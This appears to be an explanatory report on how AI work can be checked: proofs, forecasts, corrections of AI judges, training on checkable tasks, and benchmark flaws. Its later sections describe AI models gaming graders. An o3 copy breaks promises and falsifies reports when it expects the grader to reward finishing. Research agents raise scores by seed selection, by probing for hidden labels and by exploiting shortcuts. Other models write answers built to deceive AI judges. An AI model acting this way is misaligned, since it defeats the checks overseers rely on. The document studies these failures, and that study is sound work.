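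However, the checker has verified only that theorem, not that traffic keeps moving. Software that left every light on red forever would also satisfy the theorem. People still have to decide which theorems are worth proving and whether a formal statement matches what its writers meant.

A proof checker tests only whether a proof is correct, so a failed proof scores zero even if it contains a valuable new idea, and a proof can pass without teaching mathematicians anything. For most open-ended work, there is no theorem whose proof would show that the work is good. A developer can prove that a medical program never mixes up two patients' records, for example, but not that its advice is good.

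### Waiting for the outcome

A forecast of whether a company will go bankrupt within a year can be checked when the year is over. If the forecaster stated a probability p, the forecast can then be graded with the Brier score, which is a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the company goes bankrupt and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The squares make honesty the best policy. If the forecaster believes that the true probability is q but states p, the expected penalty is

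q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the second is zero only if p equals q. A confident tone can win votes from human raters, but here a forecaster who believes 70% and states 90% to sound decisive adds 0.04 to the expected penalty.

A forecaster's score on a single question depends heavily on luck. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, another is always off by 10 percentage points, and the events are about as likely as not. Their average penalties differ by only 0.01, while the difference on a single question typically varies by about 0.1. The better forecaster's average lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 400 independent questions.

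Replication can similarly check judgments about scientific claims. An AI reviewer can classify published findings as real or false, and other researchers can then repeat the experiments with new participants or samples. Rerunning the original analysis on the original data is quicker, but it checks the calculation rather than the claim. Replications can also be wrong. Suppose that 100 of 200 findings are real, and that replications succeed for 80 of the real findings and 5 of the false ones. A reviewer that classified every finding correctly would agree with the replications on 175 of the 200 findings, for a score of only 87.5%.

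Waiting for outcomes takes too long for most training. The medical training run described earlier needed scores for about 320,000 answers in each pass through its questions, and a developer can't wait months for each score. Using old questions with known outcomes is faster, but the model may have read about those outcomes in its training data.

Advice can also change the outcome that is supposed to test it. If a model warns a factory that a supplier will fail, and the factory lends the supplier money, the supplier may survive. The warning then looks wrong even though it was useful. The evaluator can't see what would have happened without the advice unless they randomly withhold it in some cases.

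### Correcting a judge with a small trusted sample

Much open-ended work offers no target, theorem or early outcome, so an AI judge has to grade it. A developer can still find out how wrong the judge is on average by asking experts to grade some of the same answers. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and the estimate is

judge's mean on all answers + mean of (expert − judge) on the sample

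Suppose an AI judge marks 10,000 answers and passes 80%. Experts and the judge then both grade another 200 answers drawn at random from the same source. The judge passes 80% of these and the experts pass 65%, a difference of 15 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from the judge's pass rate on the 10,000 answers gives an estimated expert pass rate of 80 − 15 = 65%.

In this example, the experts' grades alone would also have given 65%. The judge becomes useful when the sample happens to be unrepresentative. If the 200 answers had been slightly worse than usual, the judge might have passed 76% of them and the experts 61%. The experts' grades alone would then give 61%, but the difference would still be −15 points, so the corrected estimate would stay at 65%.

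Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. The judge's average error appears once in its mean on all answers and once, with the opposite sign, in the correction. The variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + Var(judge − expert)/m

where p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of answers that only the judge marks, and m is the number in the sample. Here the first term is 0.8 × 0.2/10,000, which is tiny. If every disagreement is a false pass, judge minus expert is 1 for 15% of the sample and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. Dividing that by 200, adding the first term and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

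With only the 200 expert grades, the standard error would be √(0.65 × 0.35/200), or about 3.4 points. Experts would have to grade about 350 answers to match the combined method's standard error, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduces the error as much as adding about 150 expert grades would.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied how large this saving can be in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), they found that if a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, correcting the judge can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. This is discouraging for developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to use as a judge.

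An inaccurate judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge disagreed with the experts on 30% of answers, with false passes and false fails equally common, it would have no overall bias, but the standard error would be about 3.9 points, larger than without the judge. A refined version of the method, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which the correction changes a decision. A student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves an AI product's answers. The mode shortens answers and the judge favors long ones, so the judge's scores show no measurable benefit. After the student grades 15 random answers from each version without knowing which is which, the corrected comparison shows that the mode helps, even though the judge is as biased as before.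 The method requires only that the sample is random and the human grades are good, so grading only suspicious-looking answers would not work.

### Why the correction expires

The correction measures a judge's error on one model's answers at one time. Suppose the developer then trains the model against this judge, and the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 90%. Subtracting the old 15 points from both rates suggests that the model improved from 65% to 75%. But training may have taught the model to write the kind of bad answer that the judge passes. If experts graded a fresh sample and passed only 60%, the judge's error would have grown to 30 points and the model would be worse than before training.

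The weak verifier's errors grew in this way in the rubric experiments, so a developer needs a new expert sample after each substantial round of training.

Applying the correction during training would not help either, because it estimates how many passes are false but doesn't identify which ones. The reinforcement learning method described earlier compares each answer's score with the average of its group. Taking 15 points off every score lowers the average by 15 points too, so the model learns the same thing it would have learned without the correction.

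A correction can fail even between two models that nobody trained against the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used questions with known answers to measure a judge's quality as

J = share of right answers passed + share of wrong answers failed − 1

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that ignores whether answers are right. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.53 for the answers of one model and only 0.18 for those of another. When Fiedler reused a single correction for both models, one biology comparison confidently ranked the more accurate model lower. On mathematics questions the same judge was about equally good for both models, with J at 0.67 and 0.64. Checking whether a correction can be shared requires trusted labels for each model, which uses up some of the saving that sharing promised.

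### Why expert labels are a weaker anchor than a proof

With more expert grades, the estimate gets closer to the experts' average verdict, which may differ from the true quality. If experts wrongly pass 5 answers in every 100 and never wrongly fail one, the estimate will be 5 points too high however many they grade, and the standard error won't include this mistake. People short of time can also become easier to mislead as a model is trained for their approval, as the reading and programming experiments showed.

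Experts also disagree with each other. *EuroExec* (2026), which used human experts to evaluate AI models on executives' decisions, acknowledges that a different group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. It also notes that adding newer models to the benchmark gets harder as the organization loses access to the original experts. By contrast, anyone can rerun a proof checker years later and get the same result.

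### What remains to judgment

A developer can combine several kinds of checks on one piece of work. For a report on a country's electricity supply, a program can check that the figures match the official statistics, the developer can compare the forecast with next year's demand, and experts can grade a sample of the policy arguments. The report can still fall short overall even if it passes all of these checks.

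In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) gives the example of a historical report in which every citation is genuine and supports its sentence, but the central claim about causes repeats another historian's view without addressing the evidence against it. Jing considers checks on facts and sources necessary, but argues that passing them doesn't show that the interpretation is sound. For work like this, the ways of tying evaluation to something checkable differ mainly in how much they leave to human or AI judges.

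| Route | What the check covers | Cost | Delay | What remains to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check single criteria | Values or claims in the answer | Low per answer, once targets or a reference source exist | Seconds to minutes | Which criteria matter, and those without a check |
| Score against published results | Performance on hidden data | High to set up, with hours of computing per attempt | Hours | Whether the measure captures what mattered, and whether the agent took a shortcut |
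| Demand a formal proof | Every step from the axioms to the statement | High to write, low to check | Usually short once the proof exists | Whether the statement is the right one and worth proving |
| Wait for the outcome | A prediction against what happened | Low for public events, high for replications | Days to years | Which questions to ask, and how much was luck |
| Correct a judge with expert grades | The judge's average error on one model's answers | Expert time for every new sample | Days to weeks | The experts' own verdicts, and the quality of any single answer |

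## Does what is learned on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

Correcting an AI judge's scores with expert grades shows how wrong the judge is on average, but doesn't improve the judge itself. Some developers therefore train their models and judges on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and hope the benefits extend to essays and advice.

People who train models on checkable tasks hope to improve both judgment and conduct on uncheckable ones. A judge that has learned to spot errors in calculations might also spot them in a policy argument, and a model rewarded for correct work might become more conscientious in general. Judgment can improve without conduct, because a model may be able to tell which answer is better and still give the one that scores higher.

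### How Kimi K2 trains its own critic

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that July, describes how the model grades its own work. K2 first learns the basics of judging from collections of ranked answers. Then, given an open-ended request such as one for a short story, it writes several answers and, as a critic, compares them in pairs against rubrics. The resulting ranking determines the reward. Some rubrics cover the company's general values, some aim to block reward hacking, and human annotators write others for particular kinds of request. The critic can weigh the rubrics against its own learned preferences, except for rubrics that the developers make mandatory.

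During the same training, K2 also works on problems with verifiable rewards, including mathematics, logic puzzles and code with tests. Its attempts at these problems continually update the critic. The report doesn't specify the form of the update, but in one plausible version, K2 writes eight solutions to an equation, a program finds that three are correct, and the critic learns to rank those three above the other five. Using fresh attempts keeps the critic up to date as K2's writing changes.

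In the earlier notation, the program supplies the true quality Q of each solution, so training can reduce the critic's error E on mathematics. Q isn't available for the short story, so the critic's error there will shrink only if it has the same cause as an error that mathematics exposes. For example, a critic that scores a confident tone too highly will often overrate confident but incorrect solutions, and correcting this could also make it a better judge of essays. But training on mathematics won't teach it to recognize a stale metaphor. It might even introduce a new bias, such as a preference for numbered steps, which suit a derivation better than a short story.

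The report says that the update "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data" and credits the whole process with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want. Its account of the loop includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the update. A fair test would be to train two copies of K2 identically, except for keeping one copy's critic frozen, and have people compare their answers to open-ended requests.

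According to the report, K2 ranked fifth overall on LMArena and first among open-source models on July 17, 2025, with more than 3,000 votes. But that ranking reflects everything that went into K2, including 15.5 trillion tokens of text and a large set of simulated tasks with tools. Voters on the site also respond to length and style.

### Do checkable tasks make better judges?

*URPO* (2025) describes a similar system, in which one model both answers and grades. For the first 100 training steps, the model trains only on checkable problems and sets of ranked answers, so it learns to judge before grading its own open-ended work. The open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval after this training, compared with 42.2 after training with a separate reward model of a similar design. The paper argues that practice in reasoning improves judging, and reports that a balanced mix of checkable problems,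 ranked answers and open-ended requests worked best overall. However, the ranked answers taught judging directly, so it is unclear how much the checkable problems contributed to the higher score.

Being good at checkable problems does not seem to be enough to make a model a good judge. *J1* (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to choose between answers to both checkable and open-ended requests. It compared this model with one built from the same Llama model using 800,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that is strong at mathematics. On JudgeBench, a test for AI judges, J1 scored 60.0% and the other model 46.0%. DeepSeek-R1 was better than J1 at judging reasoning problems, but J1 was better on difficult conversations and safety questions, so direct practice at judging seems to have helped most where skill at mathematics was least relevant.

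For creative writing, the connection with reasoning looks even weaker. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested language models on pairs of texts where one was known to be preferred. On average, the models chose the preferred text 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. The correlation between a model's reasoning ability and its accuracy was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A reward model trained specifically on preferences reached 81.8% on the English texts. Newer judges may do better, and a correlation across finished models doesn't show how much any one of them would improve with more training on checkable tasks.

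In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared an updated judge with a frozen one and found that the updated judge gave better overall results. In their system, one model sets tasks, another solves them and a judge scores the solutions. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which the researchers presume one is better because of how the system produced it. For example, they presume that an answer assembled from separately solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while rival methods declined after two. It beat them by an average of 8.0 points on open-ended benchmarks and 4.2 points on checkable ones.

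This supports one part of K2's design, keeping the critic up to date. It doesn't support the claim that checkable problems improve judgment elsewhere, because the judge's new labels did not come from checked answers. The judge may also learn bad habits from the presumed labels, such as favoring length, since an answer assembled from several parts is probably longer.

Another approach is to turn judging itself into a task with a known answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had a large "gold" judge score answers from 0 to 9 and trained smaller judges to predict those scores. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for a valid prediction was

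reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

so predicting 6 when the gold score was 9 earned 0.89. Some of the judges reasoned before scoring, having first learned from the gold judge's own reasoning, and others gave a score immediately.

Models trained against the judges that didn't reason showed the familiar pattern of rising training scores and falling gold scores. Models trained against the reasoning judges earned very high gold scores by writing responses that deceive AI judges. One small model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of the creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. The reasoning judges' predictions could be checked only against another AI judge's judgments, so the training could pass on that judge's weaknesses.

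Adding checkable problems didn't fix another attempt to train a model against a judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes a judge that scored the model's final answers without access to its hidden reasoning. When the developers also rewarded short reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. A mix in which the judge scored 70% of the prompts and a program checked the other 30% also failed. This wasn't a test of K2's method, because the developers used the program's verdicts to train the model, not the judge.

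None of these experiments compares two judges that differ only in whether they learned from checkable tasks, so the claim at the center of K2's loop remains plausible but untested.

### How much carries over to a model's answers?

The evidence is better for the models that write the answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward model had no access to the known answers that the verifier used. The table shows scores on one mathematics test and two open-ended benchmarks.

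| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

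Training on checkable mathematics alone also improved performance on open-ended tasks, producing about 45% of the AlpacaEval gain that came from training on conversation and about 71% of the Arena-Hard gain. Some of this improvement may have come from simply learning to respond to requests, because the starting model had no training as an assistant. More checkable data didn't seem to help much. General-Reasoner, a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

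In the other direction, training on conversation, which has no known answers, improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The order of training also mattered. When Yin and colleagues followed conversation training with training on checked mathematics, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, but the Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

However, AI judges produced all the open-ended scores, and training with a reward model may teach a model what such judges score highly as well as how to write better. When Yin and colleagues replaced their usual judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the ranking stayed the same, but the conversation-trained model's AlpacaEval lead over the mathematics-trained one shrank from 31 points to 13. Correcting for length and formatting on Arena-Hard left most of the gap on that benchmark. Without human ratings, it's hard to say how much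 of the remaining difference reflects real quality.

### What capability training did to o3

A model may do well on a checkable task because it does what its developers intend, or because it does whatever it expects the grader to reward. Its behavior is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI published a method for distinguishing the two, developed with Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behavior changed.

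They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents said the reverse. Both copies then did programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

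grader gap = share of comprehensions when only the grader wants them − share when only users want them

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 points. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap near zero, and one that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap.

The grader's preference must conflict with the users' preference. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and the models often inferred that the other parties shared it. A model that switched to comprehensions might therefore have been trying to please its users.

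The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes further controls. The documents never showed an AI model obeying anyone's preference, so the models couldn't imitate such behavior. The researchers repeated the test with two other matters of coding style, and with OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law in place of the users. They also trained models to please one known party and checked whether the method identified that party. It did on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader.

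Højmark and colleagues then tested four saved copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the earliest and latest copies, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and the EU law changed comparatively little, so the later copies had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The growth was clear on two of the four main task sets and uncertain on the other two.

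The researchers used the same method to test honesty. In one programming task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the work. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the roles are reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Saved copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
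|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy broke its promise close to 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so it already behaved much like a model that expects a reward for finishing. But when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early copy did. A developer who tested both copies while they held that belief could conclude that training had made the model more honest. The gap widened similarly in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

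The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents extensively to get reliable results. They found that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning by the late copy adequately explained the change. They didn't compare different kinds of reward, so the study doesn't show that checkable rewards cause more of this behavior than a reward model would.

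### When cheating spreads

Højmark and colleagues tested whether models that learn a particular cheat also become more inclined to please graders in general. They used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks, where both had learned to edit the test files. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than that cheat.

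In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to cheat can also lead a model into serious misconduct. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, though the training had never rewarded either.

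Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, reduced the spread, even though the model still learned to cheat. It is like allowing copying in one exercise so that pupils who copy don't also learn to ignore the teacher. Højmark and colleagues say it narrows the gap between what developers intend and what training rewards, but consider it only a partial remedy. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misconduct that still appears in particular contexts.

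Good conduct may also carry over to situations outside training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios, rewarding them for beneficial traits. The models' behavior improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. This is encouraging, but a model that had become better at recognizing what graders reward could also score well on such benchmarks. Measuring the grader gap before and after training would help separate the two explanations.

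### Better judgment without better conduct

The evidence about judges is compatible with the evidence about o3 because they concern different things. K2's developers want a critic that can tell good answers from bad ones. The o3 tests measure what a model does when the grader rewards something the developers don't want. Training on checkable tasks could improve a model's judgment while making its conduct worse. For example, a model that learns which errors a test suite misses can use that knowledge to review another model's code or to get its own faulty code accepted.

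In one transcript from the promise test, the late copy of o3 recalled from the documents that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that unit tests would probably decide its grade, made the promise and then broke it. The model correctly understood what its developers wanted but acted against it. The researchers chose this transcript as a clear example, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning occurs.

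*Kimi K2* predicts that grounding the critic in checkable tasks will produce robust alignment with human aims. Such alignment would require K2 to behave well even where the critic is wrong or absent. But the models that Liu and colleagues trained found weaknesses in strong judges, perhaps through ordinary trial and error alone. A model that reasons about its grader could look for such weaknesses deliberately. K2 is both the writer and the critic, which might make the critic's verdicts easier to predict.

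None of these studies measures both judgment and conduct over a training run. Researchers could take several saved copies of a model from one run, compare each copy's verdicts on open-ended work with those of experts, and measure its grader gap. If both accuracy and the gap rose, the later copies might be useful for judging other models' work but harder to trust to work unsupervised. Their verdicts would still need checking, since a model that has learned to produce what graders reward may do the same when its verdicts are graded.

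## Does a ground-truth check stop the gaming?

Research is open-ended, but a program can score the results of some research problems against ground truth. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of AI agents at Anthropic that worked on one such problem. The agents scored far higher than the researchers had, but they also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

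### A research problem with a score

The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. It matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main version of the task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. A small teacher model labels the training examples, getting many of them wrong, and a student model eight times larger learns from those labels. The researchers hide the true labels from the agents and use them for scoring.

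The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

where the best accuracy is what the same student reaches when it trains on the true labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

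Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

The comparison favors the agents somewhat. They worked for a combined 800 hours and could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from choosing whatever happened to suit the test questions. Still, several of their methods seem reasonable apart from their scores. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly by comparing it with the untrained student's prediction, and then trains the student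 on the corrected labels.

### How the agents gamed it

Besides the chat task, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built two tasks in which a model predicts whether a solution is correct, one for mathematics problems and one for programming problems. On the mathematics task, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. On the programming task, they identified which solutions came from the same AI model and which models were usually right. Both shortcuts predict the labels without showing anything about how to learn from a weak teacher.

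The agents also exploited luck. Training involves random choices, which a number called the seed determines, and the agents tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one. Suppose 100 seeds produce equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the test has 1,000 questions. Chance typically moves a score by about 1.4 points, so the best of the 100 would score about 73.6%. With the teacher and the best accuracy from the earlier example, that lifts the PGR from 0.50 to 0.68. (Models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller.)

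Some agents recovered a few of the hidden labels by watching how the score changed when they altered their predictions slightly. On the programming task, others ignored both the teacher and the student and ran the programs to see whether they worked.

The scoring program worked correctly throughout, since the agents' predictions did match the true labels. Running a program is also an excellent way to find out whether it works. But the researchers wanted to measure how well a strong model can learn from a weak one, and the score measures that only if the predictions come from such learning.

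None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

Out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ from the training data, also missed some of the shortcuts. The mathematics test, for example, included problems from a different competition, but the shortcuts worked on those too. Such a test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new data.

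Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore had the agents develop their methods on the chat task, which was harder to game, and then tested whether the methods transferred to the other two tasks. They could retune a method's settings but not change how it worked. The agents' best method succeeded on both tasks. Another succeeded on mathematics but failed on programming. It relied on the student's own untrained judgments, which were much weaker in programming.

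The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Anthropic's production systems, training Claude Sonnet 4 to predict which replies people find helpful. The result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only one way. The high PGR was real for two small models and one kind of data, but it was a poor guide to how the method would perform elsewhere.

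### A second attempt with stronger safeguards

In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up in which Claude looked for ways to train other models out of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each failure, the score was the share of the "safety gap" that a method closed on several public benchmarks. A method that raises a model from 40 to 91 out of 100 closes 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85%.

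This time a monitoring agent read each method before Claude could run it. Anthropic rejected methods that made the model worse on a set of other tests, which ruled out the easy solution of a model that refuses everything. It also kept some benchmarks from Claude and used them only at the end.

Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on the withheld benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals, and Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

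A production test went better than the one in April. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early copy of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of that copy's safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released version of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic then had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). The safeguards had not stopped the agents from trying, but the results on withheld benchmarks make it unlikely that cheating explains most of the improvement. These results don't establish whether the models became safer in real use. Anthropic says its benchmarks are only proxies for real misconduct, and it didn't test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning.

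### When the tests are wrong

In Anthropic's experiments, the labels were correct, but the agents bypassed the task. In other evaluations, the check itself gives wrong results. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model gets the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. The benchmark was the standard measure of models' programming ability for about a year and a half. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

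OpenAI had asked engineers to examine the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. Many had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests looked for a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests covered more than the description asked for. One description reported a single fault, but its tests checked the repair of three.

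The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because o3 found them hard. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best published score was then 80.9%, so there was little room left for honest improvement.

Models could also pass by remembering the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description never asked for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A competent programmer who hadn't seen the answer would fail tests like these.

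OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so some of their passes must have come from broken ones. The engineers in the audit also found many tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

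Agents that deal with customers or computer systems are even harder to score, because the task includes an environment as well as an answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch common mistakes. The checklist distinguishes task validity, which means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, from outcome validity, which means that the score correctly shows whether the agent succeeded.

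One example is τ-bench, where an agent handles customer service for an airline. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it, and the agent should look up the rule and refuse. An agent that did nothing also passed these tasks, and it scored 38% on the airline tasks overall, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and outcome validity in seven. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated success by 31 percentage points because its randomly generated test inputs didn't cover enough cases. For example, if a function is supposed to replace negative numbers with zero and every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero would pass.

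A more recent audit examined CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known security flaws. The agent has to write an input that triggers a given flaw, and it passes if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. A computer can apply this rule exactly, but *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) found that 338 of the tasks (22.4%) have inconsistent materials. In 110 of them, the description and the official repair both concern a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. In most of the others, the "repaired" version still contains a flaw that fits the description, so an input that triggers it can crash both versions and fail.

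Consistent materials don't fully solve the problem. In one task, the intended flaw was in how a text-layout library reads a certain kind of table in a font file. The agent found an unrelated flaw elsewhere in the library and passed because the repaired version happened to fix it too. Ding and Wu examined all 1,286 passes from one run of the model GLM-5.3. When they counted only inputs that triggered the intended flaw, the pass rate fell from 85.3% to 78.8%. AI models made many of these judgments, and Ding and Wu say the verdicts on individual inputs still need independent confirmation.

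The agent in the font example may not have been gaming the rule. It found a real flaw but received credit for a different one. If developers used CyberGym's rule as a reward, however, training would reinforce anything that crashed the old version but not the new one, and an agent would have little incentive to follow the description.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker doesn't make mistakes of this kind, but the formal statement it receives may not match what its writers meant.

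A well-known problem in mathematics is whether a box can have edges, face diagonals and a long inner diagonal that all have whole-number lengths. If someone states this formally but forgets to require that the edges be longer than zero, a box with edges of 3, 4 and 0 qualifies. Its face diagonals are 5, 4 and 3, and its inner diagonal is 5. An AI system could submit this in seconds, and the checker would correctly accept it, although a box with no height is a rectangle and does not help solve the problem.

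Contradictory assumptions do more damage, because any claim follows from them. If a statement about a payment program begins "for every order that contains fewer than zero items", it can go on to say that the program never overcharges or that it always does, and both versions are true because there are no such orders. In a long specification, two assumptions that each look reasonable can contradict each other without anyone noticing.

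An AI system that searches for the easiest proof will tend to find such gaps. They are in the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, so a mathematician can read it closely even when the proof runs to thousands of lines. A mathematician can also test the statement by trying to prove simple consequences of it. Here, trying to prove that every such box has a positive volume would fail immediately and reveal the gap.

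A correct statement can also cover less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is much stronger than passing a test suite, but if the limit were 1,000 bytes, the proof would not cover an input of 1,001 bytes. It also doesn't cover multithreaded programs or show that the test programs compute the right results.

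### How often do current agents cheat?

Evaluators disagree about what counts as cheating. NIST includes any violation of the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no explicit rule or didn't understand that it was doing something wrong. This definition is sensible for judging a measurement. If an agent finds the fix for a bug in the project's own version history, as some did on SWE-bench Verified, its score is too high even if nobody told it not to look. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because a model that does the work as intended scores lower than one that exploits them.

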